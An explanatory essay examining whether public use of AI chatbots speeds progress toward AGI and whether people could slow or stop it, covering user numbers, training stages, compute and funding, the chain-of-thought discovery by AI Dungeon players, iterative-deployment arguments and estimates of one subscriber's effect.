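# Does public use of AI speed progress toward AGI, and can people slow or stop it?

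## What the two questions ask, and how AI systems are built and paid for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and meanwhile they sell or give away their current AI as chatbots, coding assistants and other products. More than a billion people use these products. Some observers think this use brings AGI closer, and others doubt it. There is also disagreement about whether people could slow or stop the work if they wanted to.

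The audience for AI has grown quickly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures recorded in Simon Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to 750 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In August, Google announced that the app had passed 1 billion in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). The two companies' totals can't be added to get a number of people, because OpenAI's is weekly and Google's is monthly, and many people use both.

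"Users" here includes people who chat with an assistant at home, employees who use AI at work, and developers who build products with it. OpenAI's work tools, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had over 35 million weekly users in September 2026, and 2.5 million businesses used its products, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026).

### A question about causes and a question about power

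Whether mass use speeds progress is a question of cause and effect. The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise, and it can be much smaller than it first appears. If a subscriber cancels a $20-a-month plan, a company with spare capacity loses $20 a month, but a company with more would-be customers than it can serve may sell the freed capacity to someone else and lose almost nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in 2026 that customer demand had consistently exceeded its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A hundred million cancellations would have a larger effect because there would not be enough waiting customers to replace them all.

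Whether people can slow or stop AGI development depends on who can change what AI companies do and whether enough of those people would act together.

Whether public use of AI speeds progress toward AGI and whether people can slow or stop it are separate questions. Users' money might bring AGI forward by several years, yet users could still be unable to stop it if investors, governments and rivals abroad would continue without them and reach AGI later. Or use might matter very little because the companies could finance their research from other sources. People could still have influence as voters, whether or not they have ever used a chatbot, because legislatures can restrict chips, data centres or the training of large models.

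Slowing AGI development is also different from stopping it. Slowing it means making AGI arrive later than it otherwise would, and raising costs for the few leading companies may be enough to do that. Stopping it means preventing AGI for as long as the stop holds, which requires binding everyone who could build it, including whoever would gain most from being the only exception.

### What counts as AGI

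The term "AGI" has never had an agreed meaning. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. The paper also argues that the lack of an agreed measure makes it harder to know how close AGI is. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed replacing a single threshold with a series of levels, based on how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it covers.

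Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a bar that is easier to test by requiring an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. The 2024 and 2025 models they tested fell short overall but far outperformed people on some specific tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, singles out long-term memory storage as one of the gaps. Models have advanced a good deal since those tests.

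Other researchers had used different criteria for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Bubeck and colleagues credited GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with a form of general intelligence because it solved unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. François Chollet had argued in 2019 that high scores of this kind show skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, and provide little evidence of intelligence.

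The vagueness of "AGI" matters more for the second question than for the first. People can ask whether AI is improving faster or slower without agreeing on what counts as AGI. But a ban on building AGI needs a definition that an inspector could check, and some definitions already cover existing systems.

The definition of AGI also affects what users could contribute. If AI systems still need reliable memory, it is unclear whether a billion more conversations would supply it. If AGI has to work on its own for weeks, records of people delegating long jobs to AI agents look more valuable than small talk. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the adult-parity definition does not settle whether a system that performs well only when prompted would qualify.

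### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its models go through several stages of training, and the public can affect each stage in a different way.

The first stage of training is pretraining. A network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, works through an enormous quantity of text and predicts the next fragment of a word at every point. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right fragment likelier next time. The resulting text predictor has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions well. The public contributes to this stage mainly by having written some of the text. A person's old forum posts may be in the data whether or not that person has ever used a chatbot, so giving up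 AI does not remove them.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Until the start of 2025, it had two main steps at all the labs, according to OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (LLM stands for large language model). In supervised finetuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people prefer. Training then uses the second model's scores as the reward signal, making high-scoring behaviour more likely.

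Much of this human work is paid. Tom's Guide reported in *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* that a leaked document from Surge AI, a data-labelling firm, listed more than 120 sites that gig workers could use, and over 50 that they could not, when writing prompts and answers for Claude's human-feedback stage. Ordinary users can contribute to this stage too, when a company keeps their conversations as examples or their thumbs-up clicks as ratings.

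In 2025 labs added another major training stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as a mathematical question with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. Because no person has to judge the results, the training can run for much longer. Karpathy called the older steps thin by comparison. In a passage quoted on Willison's blog, he added that the new stage had taken up compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models, that labs had meant for pretraining. He attributed most of the year's progress to this stage, with models staying about the same size while the reinforcement learning runs grew longer. The researcher Sebastian Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, likewise found that this method dominated the year, while pretraining remained the foundation for everything else.

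This limits one way users can contribute to training. A thumbs-up click is clearly useful to a system that learns from human ratings, but it has no role when a program marks the work. Users might still contribute by showing which tasks are worth building tests for, and some newer methods learn from what users do with a model's output.

Once a model is finished, the company runs it to answer people's requests, which is called inference. Nearly all users interact with AI at this stage, and some of them pay to do so.

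### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025 and half for inference. In 2024, research and training had the larger share. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on them that year, and Epoch AI's spending data lists $1.8 billion for inference.

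Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that 9.6% of the $5 billion went into training the models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. They also found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had just published their accounts. These figures measure dollars rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so the gap between final training and everything else is probably narrower when measured in computation.

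Anthropic's spending leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware worked out from the company's filing that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. It spent at most $640 million on free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

Over a few months, public use may slow research, although these figures could suggest the opposite. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool, so a chip being used to serve customers is not available for experiments. Use helps research later, when revenue pays for more chips, and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If use fell suddenly this winter, the company would still have the computing power it ordered in 2025.

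The large share of spending that goes to exploration also matters for whether people can stop progress toward AGI. If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can copy the result for much less, as Denain and Wu note. If the leading companies stopped, others could still learn from their published findings and finished products.

### Who pays

The money comes from customers, from investors and, for some labs, from a parent company with other business.

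Only a small share of users pay directly. In March 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI* (2026). Businesses brought in over 40% of the company's revenue, which was then $2 billion a month. OpenAI described a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, which lead to better products, which bring in revenue for more compute. This loop depends on revenue, unlike the data flywheel, in which use produces data that improves the model. OpenAI described it while announcing that it had raised capital, when a company has good reason to present its growth as self-sustaining.

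The $122 billion in that announcement came from investors and equals about five years of revenue at the rate then. Investors put in money because they expect customers later, so even non-paying users have some influence, because a growing audience makes that expectation easier to believe. The balance between investor and customer money can shift fast. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so customers covered little more than a third of its costs. In the first half of 2026 they covered about 96%. Amazon has put about $18 billion into the company and Google about $23 billion, and both also rent it computing power and resell Claude, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

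Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab don't need such outside backers, because they belong to companies that earn their money elsewhere. Google's search business alone took in $63 billion between July and September 2026, and its parent, Alphabet, planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Someone who avoids Gemini but searches on Google therefore still helps pay for Gemini. Alphabet's income did not cover all its spending, however. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion, and it issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

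### Acting alone and acting together

Anyone who would like AGI to come later faces a collective-action problem, in which each person does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed. For example, ten households might share a garden where an hour of weeding costs a household £10 in lost leisure and makes the garden worth £3 more to each of the ten. If every household weeds for an hour, each gains £30 and loses £10, so it ends up £20 better off. But whatever the others do, a household that doesn't weed saves £10 and gives up only £3, so it is £7 better off not weeding. If all ten reason this way, nobody weeds and each household misses out on the £20.

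A person who gives up AI bears all the inconvenience but shares any benefit of slower progress with the whole world. Many people see no benefit in slower progress, so they don't face this problem. The labs are in a similar position with one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities, yet his company launched its Opus 5.5 model after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as Business Today noted in *Anthropic IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz inferred from the company's filing that it will hold back only if the whole industry does.

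There are four views on these questions. The first is that the public as a whole drives AI forward through the data it supplies, the money it spends and the uses it invents. The second is that no single person's restraint could make a difference, so nobody has a reason to abstain in order to slow AI. The third is that AGI will come whatever any person, company or government decides. The fourth is that organised people can slow or even stop it as customers, workers or voters. Only the last two views directly contradict each other. A person can consistently believe that her own subscription changes nothing, that a billion subscriptions change a great deal, and that a law would change more.

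## The view that the public collectively drives AI forward

The view that the public as a whole drives AI forward rests on an argument with four premises:

1. When people use AI, they supply data and money, they invent new ways to use the models, and their numbers show investors and rivals that demand exists.
2. Labs turn these things into stronger models.
3. Without mass use, labs would have less of them or would get them later.
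4. A group that supplies something that speeds up a process shares in causing the result.

Therefore users, taken together, share in causing AI progress.

Most of the dispute is about whether labs would be worse off without mass use, since they might get ratings from paid workers and money from investors instead. The conclusion applies only to the public as a group, and it leaves open whether faster progress is good or bad.

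Some people who hold this view want progress to slow down. When OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a better version of ChatGPT in early 2023, people worried about AI risk debated whether paying would help bring about what they feared. In 2024, after several safety researchers left OpenAI, one subscriber cancelled and urged others to do the same. The subscriber also advised against using the free version, because a free user's data might be worth more to the company than the fee. Some people who wanted to stop funding OpenAI paid instead for Claude, which is made by Anthropic, another frontier lab.

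OpenAI describes much the same process and welcomes it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company wrote that more use of AI would do good and that it wanted to promote it. It expected wide access to bring "more and better research" and more people with new ideas. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company learns from its systems' "interactions with the world". OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an interest in presenting use as a public good. But its critics agree with Altman that use contributes to development, though they disagree with him about whether that is good.

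### A model of many small choices

Marv K (2023), in *Intelligence allocation from a Mean Field Game Theory perspective*, tried to turn the argument into mathematics on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. A mean field game is a model with so many players that each one responds to the average behaviour of the rest and has almost no effect on that average. Here the players are people deciding how much of their thinking to hand to ChatGPT. The model has these parts:

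- There are N people, and person i has intelligence Xᵢ, which changes over time.
- Each person chooses a number αᵢ between 0 and 1. At 0 the person does a task unaided, and at 1 ChatGPT does it.
- The average intelligence of all the people is m.
- Each person's payoff is the number of tasks solved by a final date. If the AI's intelligence passes a threshold before then, everyone dies and the payoff is zero.

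Intelligence then changes according to this equation:

dXᵢ = [αᵢb₁ + (1 − αᵢ)b₂]dt + σdWᵢ

The last term is random noise. The term b₁ is how fast people improve by solving tasks themselves. For b₁, Marv K suggests a₁Xᵢ/(1 + d₁Xᵢ), which levels off as a person gets more intelligent. The term b₂ is how fast the AI improves when people use it. Marv K makes b₂ rise with m, on the assumption that more intelligent users improve the AI more, and subtracts a large penalty once m passes the threshold.

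The trade-off is that using ChatGPT gets more done today, but working unaided builds a person's own skill, and everyone's combined use brings the danger closer. Marv K wrote two further equations, one for how intelligence spreads across the population and one for each person's best choice, but solved neither, so the model has no result.

The equations also have two terms the wrong way round. Because αᵢ multiplies b₁, a person who leaves everything to ChatGPT gets the benefit of practising alone. More seriously, the equations have no variable for the AI itself, and the average intelligence of the people triggers the disaster.

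A simpler model is closer to what Marv K wanted to describe. Let A be the AI's ability, let g be the yearly progress that labs would make with no public use, and let k be the extra progress if everyone used AI for everything. If people hand over an average share ᾱ of their work, then:

dA/dt = g + kᾱ

Suppose AGI is 100 points away, labs alone add 8 points a year, and universal use adds 2 more. AGI then takes 10 years if everyone uses AI and 12.5 years if nobody does. If use adds only 0.1 points and labs add 9.9, giving up AI altogether delays AGI by about five weeks. The dispute about premise 3 is entirely about the size of k compared with g, which the equation doesn't settle.

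In a comment on Marv K's post, Mitchell Porter objected that ChatGPT did not even remember its conversations, so, taken literally, it did not improve at all from being used. He added that users do give OpenAI feedback that can help it improve the product. Porter's literal point is correct, because running a model does not change its parameters. Use affects later models only through what people do afterwards, such as when a company trains on stored conversations or spends the fees on research, or when a user publishes a useful trick. So k depends largely on companies' decisions and can change with them.

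Porter also thought the model should include alignment, meaning how well the AI's goals fit what people want, because a highly intelligent AI threatens human survival only if it is misaligned. Marv K accepted both points and suggested representing each user's values and the AI's values as lists of numbers, with the distance between the lists measuring misalignment. With that change, heavier use would no longer be purely harmful in the model, because users could make the AI safer as well as more capable.

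### What people build and discover

Developers contribute by building on models that labs have trained. They usually pay for access through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to a model and receive its reply. Their products bring in customers who would never have used the model directly, and sometimes give the public a way to experiment with it.

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by a small company called Latitude, is an early example. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. From July 2020, players could pay about $5 a month for a version that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Some of them used it to test what GPT-3 could do instead of playing the adventure. Others set up scenes in which a human talks to a friendly and helpful AI, which is close to the format that ChatGPT later used.

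The players' best-known discovery was that GPT-3 did better on problems when it wrote out the steps. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong when it had to answer at once. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was documenting GPT-3 at the time, reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that players and early API users found a way to get correct answers in July 2020. They wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character works through the problem step by step. The journalist Alex Reisner brought the discovery to a wider audience in The Atlantic in April 2026. He credited gamers on the message board 4chan and argued that the "reasoning" AI companies now advertise copies their trick.

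Gwern gives two reasons why the trick works. First, a model that gets each step right with probability P gets n steps in a row right with probability Pⁿ. With five steps, 90% reliability per step gives a correct answer about 59% of the time, and 99% gives one about 95% of the time. So a prompt that makes each step a little easier can make the final answer much more likely to be right. Second, he speculates that GPT-3 had no working memory apart from the text it was processing, so writing down an intermediate result let it use that result in the next step.

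Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* records one of these experiments. Working in AI Dungeon, Robertson asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers and questioned it until it produced a workable method. He then had one copy of the model remove the first number from the list and another copy add that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the total correctly went from 9 to 12 to 16 to 21. The model had trouble with larger numbers, once answering 483 for 455 plus 38 because it failed to carry correctly. Robertson designed the steps and corrected mistakes, and some readers could not get similar results. Still, modern AI agents have a similar structure, in which a program calls a model repeatedly and passes on the result each time.

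Good evidence supports the players' claim to have come first. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) credited Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid with using dialogues to make GPT-3 break problems into steps. They said such methods had spread mainly through blogs and social media, among users of OpenAI's API and AI Dungeon. Their paper appeared in February 2021, eleven months before Google researchers published the paper that made "chain-of-thought prompting" famous. The underlying idea was older, since researchers at DeepMind had trained a model to write out its working on algebra problems in 2017, and Robertson himself called his idea unoriginal. The players' contribution was to find that a large general-purpose model could do this without extra training.

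It is harder to show that the players' discovery sped AI up. Conjecture, an AI safety company, claims in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that it did, once it became public. Conjecture wrote that step-by-step prompting stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that labs then began training models to do it, which made them much more capable. The dates suggest a shorter delay, because Reynolds and McDonell described the method within seven months. There is also a good argument that the players made little difference. Writing out the steps is obvious to try on a mathematics problem, and people inside labs had discussed it. On this account, the method caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it. According to Gwern's own history, several academic groups rediscovered it, which suggests that the labs would have found it without the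 players.

Conjecture also argued that even a small early advance can matter greatly because progress compounds. A critic in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replied that compounding doesn't increase the time saved if ability grows exponentially. Suppose ability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10%. The discovery puts the field ln(1.1)/ln(2) years, or about 50 days, ahead of schedule. Every later milestone also comes about 50 days early, even though the gap in ability between the two scenarios keeps growing.

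Conjecture responded that an extra $2 billion of investment growing by 20% a year becomes about $12 billion in ten years. That is true, but it doesn't answer the critic's question, which was about timing. Another commenter thought Conjecture could still be right if growth is faster than exponential.

The critic's method, estimating how long everyone else would have taken to make the same advance, is a sensible way to value what users invent. The players were about 18 months ahead of Google's chain-of-thought paper. Labs seem to have made little use of that lead, so the players probably brought later progress forward by much less than 18 months.

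Labs were also mostly responsible for turning the trick into today's reasoning models. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that at the start of 2025, models generally reasoned step by step only when prompted, and that most new models later did so by default. That change depended on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Reisner's charge of copying is fair about the starting idea but leaves out this training.

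The episode does show that a lab may not know what its released model can do. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the famous chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the one that introduced GPT-3, so a public model had been far more capable than researchers thought. The players had noticed this within weeks of getting access. A large public tries many things that a lab's staff would not, which is probably the best reason to expect more inventions from users.

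Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let the public change the model itself. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* describes experiments by a research group that began as volunteers. The group gave models nested arithmetic problems and, in one version, showed them worked examples and let them write any number of intermediate steps. When such groups publish their methods, frontier labs can use them for free. But good open-weight models also take customers away from frontier labs, so this work could speed up the field while leaving the leading companies with less money. Outsiders could also keep improving the published models if the labs stopped.

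### ChatGPT's audience as a signal to rivals

People can also affect AI progress by using AI in large numbers. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its rivals already knew the technology. OpenAI had sold developers access to GPT-3 since 2020, and Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. But the number of people who wanted to use a chatbot was a surprise.

Rivals and investors reacted within weeks. On 21 December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected teams to respond to ChatGPT. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and said in April that it would merge its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Conjecture thought in February 2023 that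 leading researchers had been under little market pressure before ChatGPT.

The timing suggests that the public's response mattered more than the technology. If only a few thousand enthusiasts had used ChatGPT, Google would have had little reason to fear for its search business, however good the answers were. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* says that ChatGPT "changed everything" and asks whether OpenAI had become a consumer technology company. In December 2025, Altman said on television that the world had never adopted another technology so fast (Fortune, 2025).

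There is a serious case that the race would have come anyway. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the public could use ChatGPT. Google had presented PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, that April, and Anthropic had an early, unreleased version of Claude. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. The idea behind this spending, that larger models trained with more compute would keep getting better, was also well known. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020, Gwern expected the decade to be eventful, depending on how fast compute grew and how much people invested in larger models.

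These facts make it very likely that better models would have appeared in 2023 even without ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence about later years. Gwern's forecast depended on investment, which ChatGPT's popularity encouraged. GPT-4 already existed, but companies still had to build the data centres they planned after 2022. The public's response probably brought large-scale spending forward by between several months and a couple of years, though this estimate can't be tested.

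The unreleased chatbots also weaken the claim that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT was what mattered. If OpenAI had waited, another company would probably have released a chatbot before long, and the public would probably have liked that one too. This reduces OpenAI's importance but not the public's.

Demand probably has less effect as a signal now than it did in 2022, when Google and investors learned something new from it. Once they had reorganised their companies and ordered their chips, another hundred million users mainly confirmed a decision they had already made, though new users still bring revenue.

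### The case for gradual release

If public use speeds up AI, a company that worries about AGI needs a reason to encourage that use. OpenAI's reason is a strategy it calls iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable systems one after another, watches how people use them and improves its safety measures before the next release.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now expects AGI to arrive through a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If AGI came as a sudden jump instead, a lab could learn little about it from today's systems and would be wise to treat them with great caution. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's release to a Rorschach test because people who expected a jump saw it as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance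 to learn.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argues that gradual release gives people and governments time to experience the technology and make rules while the stakes are fairly low. Altman repeated this in 2026, writing that society has to deal with each level of ability in turn and needs time to do it.

OpenAI says that it learned this approach after initially holding back GPT-2, an earlier language model, in 2019 for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of *How we think about safety and alignment* but accused the company of rewriting the story of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had released successively larger versions of GPT-2 over several months, so the caution it now treats as a mistake was itself a form of gradual release.

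Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made another argument for early release in a passage that Conjecture quoted. If researchers avoid a useful technique, he argued, people underestimate AI for longer, and change comes faster and more abruptly when they find out. This hidden potential is called an overhang. If Christiano is right, slower progress later partly offsets the speed that users add today, so AGI arrives earlier by less than it first seems.

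Conjecture replied that removing an overhang is no different in practice from discovering new abilities, and both bring dangerous systems closer. A commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that early release is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have revealed the abilities anyway, and if revealing them early doesn't lead to more investment or new insights later. ChatGPT probably met the first condition, since other companies had similar models, but it didn't meet the second, because its success set off a wave of investment. Christiano's argument may still show that an early release does less harm than it appears to, but it can't show that ChatGPT's release did none.

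OpenAI has acknowledged part of this problem. It listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could outweigh the benefits of deployment, and said it would change its plans significantly if that happened. It did not say how it would recognise when the harms outweighed the benefits. It also expected the last stages before very powerful AI to go quickly even if the transition began slowly. That weakens the argument about time to adapt, because society would have the least time when the systems were most dangerous.

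The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, made a similar point in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI objects that OpenAI is unclear about what it means by "continuous" progress, which could still be very fast. MIRI also argues that OpenAI's plan for surviving superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions, and that the company should have to prove them.

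People can adopt AI quickly even when its abilities improve in small steps. Fortune reported that Altman, in the same television interview where he described how fast ChatGPT spread, said he was worried about the rate of change and that OpenAI could get the introduction wrong. Governments have had some chance to respond between releases. Before OpenAI made GPT-5.6 widely available in 2026, it spent weeks in talks with senior US officials and made "many changes", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman did not describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they made the models safer.

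The clearest recent evidence that use teaches a lab about safety comes from a model that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before letting a limited group use it again. The company took this as support for iterative deployment. The episode supports trying a system in real work before relying on it, but OpenAI learned these lessons from a small number of people inside the company, without a public launch that could attract new investment or alarm its rivals.

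## The view that one person's choice makes no difference

A person can accept that the public as a whole speeds up AI progress and still see no reason to stop using AI herself. One user leaving ChatGPT would have almost no effect on OpenAI. This is the inefficacy argument, according to which an act isn't wrong, or isn't worth avoiding, if it changes nothing on its own.

The argument has two forms. In the small-share form, a subscriber has some effect, but it is too small to matter. Her $20 a month was one part in 100 million of OpenAI's revenue in March 2026. In the zero-effect form, she has no effect, because the lab would spend just as much without her money. The zero-effect form is stronger if it is true, because even a tiny effect on something very important may be worth avoiding.

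Masley argues in *For the climate, little things don't add up* that little things often don't add up, contrary to a popular answer to the small-share form. If a habit causes one ten-thousandth of a person's carbon emissions, it probably causes about one ten-thousandth of the world's, so it remains a poor target even if everyone gives it up. He estimates that all AI together produced 0.07% of global emissions in 2024.

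That reasoning refutes the case for campaigns against habits whose combined effect is trivial. The combined effect of paying for AI isn't trivial if the worry is progress toward AGI, because customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs. Masley's advice to compare actions is more applicable here. In his example, a woman who works for a year on a 500-person committee to keep a nuclear plant open prevents 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide as her share, while a man who goes vegan for a year prevents 0.4 tonnes. Someone who wants AI progress to slow could likewise ask whether the effort of giving up AI would achieve more elsewhere.

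### Whether a lab spends less when a customer leaves

In the debate over paying for ChatGPT, one participant argued that subscribing has no effect because OpenAI wasn't short of funds and could sell a billion dollars' worth of shares if it needed another billion. If a company worth $500 billion raises $10 billion, the new investors end up with 10/510 of it, or 1.96%. If extra subscriptions had made the company worth $505 billion, they would have got 10/515, or 1.94%. Either way, the company has $10 billion to spend, and the extra subscriptions only leave the existing shareholders with a slightly larger part of the company.

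The same participant said the answer might be different for someone who spent a large sum, whose use led other people to start, or who belonged to a boycott big enough for the company to notice.

In *Against Vibes Part 2*, Bowman, an academic at the University of British Columbia, argues that investors and lenders keep the AI industry going, that it seems to lose money on most subscriptions, and that it would be just as powerful if everyone on earth boycotted it. This description fits 2025, when Anthropic still depended mainly on investors, much better than it fits 2026. Bowman still largely refuses to pay for AI, having spent $10 on experiments, and considers this an important line to draw even if it has no direct effect.

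A subscription can also matter even to a lab that depends on investors' money, because it is evidence that people will pay for the product. It can therefore attract more money than it brings in. Each subscription is very weak evidence on its own, but investors look at the total.

Which side is right depends on how a lab sets its budget. If it decides what to spend and then sells enough shares to raise that amount, a higher valuation only reduces dilution. If it sells a fixed percentage of itself and spends whatever that raises, a higher valuation means more spending. Real labs probably do some of both. A lab that is turning investors away is closer to the first case, and one that has to bargain for money is closer to the second.

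### The price of an offset

In 2025 a Claude subscriber who donates to AI safety charities tried to put a number on the harm of subscribing. The aim was to find out how much a person would have to donate to cancel that harm. The model takes for granted that faster progress is bad, because the resulting AI might kill everyone, and it has four inputs:

- A dollar of revenue adds about $7 to a company's valuation, which was the typical ratio for a startup in 2025. Anthropic had raised money at 36 times its revenue, but the modeller put the excess down to hopes about future products.
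- Companies raise and spend between 5% and 20% of their valuation.
- Frontier AI companies spend $66 billion in 2026.
- Offsetting all the harm of that spending would take 10 to 100 times what the AI safety field spends, which the modeller put at $30 million to $100 million a year. The total is therefore somewhere between $300 million and $10 billion.

On these estimates, a dollar paid to a lab adds $7 to its valuation and 10% of that, or 70 cents, to its spending. If donating $2 billion would offset the harm of all $66 billion in spending, donating about 2 cents would offset the harm of that 70 cents.

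The modeller used ranges of values instead of single ones, and the model produced a mean of $0.87 in donations for each dollar of subscription and a median of $0.06. On a $20 monthly plan, the mean comes to about $17 and the median to $1.20.

The mean and median differ so much because the model multiplies uncertain quantities together. When several of them are high at once, the result is enormous, while the lowest possible result is close to zero. If nine of ten equally likely cases call for a donation of 6 cents and the tenth calls for $8.16, the median is 6 cents and the mean is 87 cents, though no case is close to 87 cents. The median indicates how much harm a subscription probably does, while the mean is the average harm to expect when unlikely disasters are counted. For someone deciding how much to donate, the mean is the better guide in principle, but it depends almost entirely on the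 values that the modeller knows least about.

Using the listed inputs, with spending at 20% of valuation and a total cost of $10 billion, a ratio of 7 to 1 gives only 21 cents. Reaching $1.09 takes a ratio of about Anthropic's 36 to 1. An average of 87 cents therefore requires some cases well outside the round figures.

The model has other weaknesses, some of which the modeller pointed out. The cost of offsetting the harm is a guess, and the model assumes that enough money would make AI safe, which the modeller called clearly false. The $66 billion figure looks too low even under the model's own assumptions, which are that three companies make up half the industry and that the money they raised in 2025 will last 18 months. The sums listed for those companies total $63 billion, which would imply $84 billion a year for the whole industry. The model also counts the capital that a fee helps to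 attract but not the fee itself, part of which a lab can spend directly.

### From dollars to seconds

The same inputs give a rough estimate of how long one subscription could fund the industry. A $240-a-year plan adds $1,680 to a lab's valuation at 7 times revenue, and 10% of that is $168 of extra spending. At $66 billion a year, the industry spends $168 in about 0.08 seconds. Ten million subscriptions would fund about nine days.

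Spending has grown a lot since the model's author chose that figure. Alphabet alone planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. If that were the whole industry's budget, one subscription would pay for about 0.026 seconds of spending, and ten million would pay for three days. At $600 billion, ten million would pay for about one day. Capital spending also covers data centres for search and other business, so these figures show only that each subscriber matters less as the industry grows, not by how much.

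These figures measure spending, not progress. If the industry lost nine days' worth of money, AGI would not necessarily come nine days later. A lab could cut advertising instead of research, or its research might be limited by a shortage of chips or ideas rather than cash.

Even if the conversion were exact, the small-share form wouldn't settle whether one person's choice matters. A delay of 0.026 seconds for each of about 8 billion people adds up to between six and seven years of human life. If AGI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone when it arrived, the delay would be worth about eight months of life on average, in return for one person giving up a chatbot for a year. Someone who expects AGI to cure diseases would count the delay as a loss of similar size. People who disagree about AGI should therefore also disagree about whether giving up a subscription does good.

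### Small effects and small chances

The philosophical case against ignoring small contributions comes mostly from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit argued that people make mistakes in "moral mathematics" when they treat very small effects or chances as zero.

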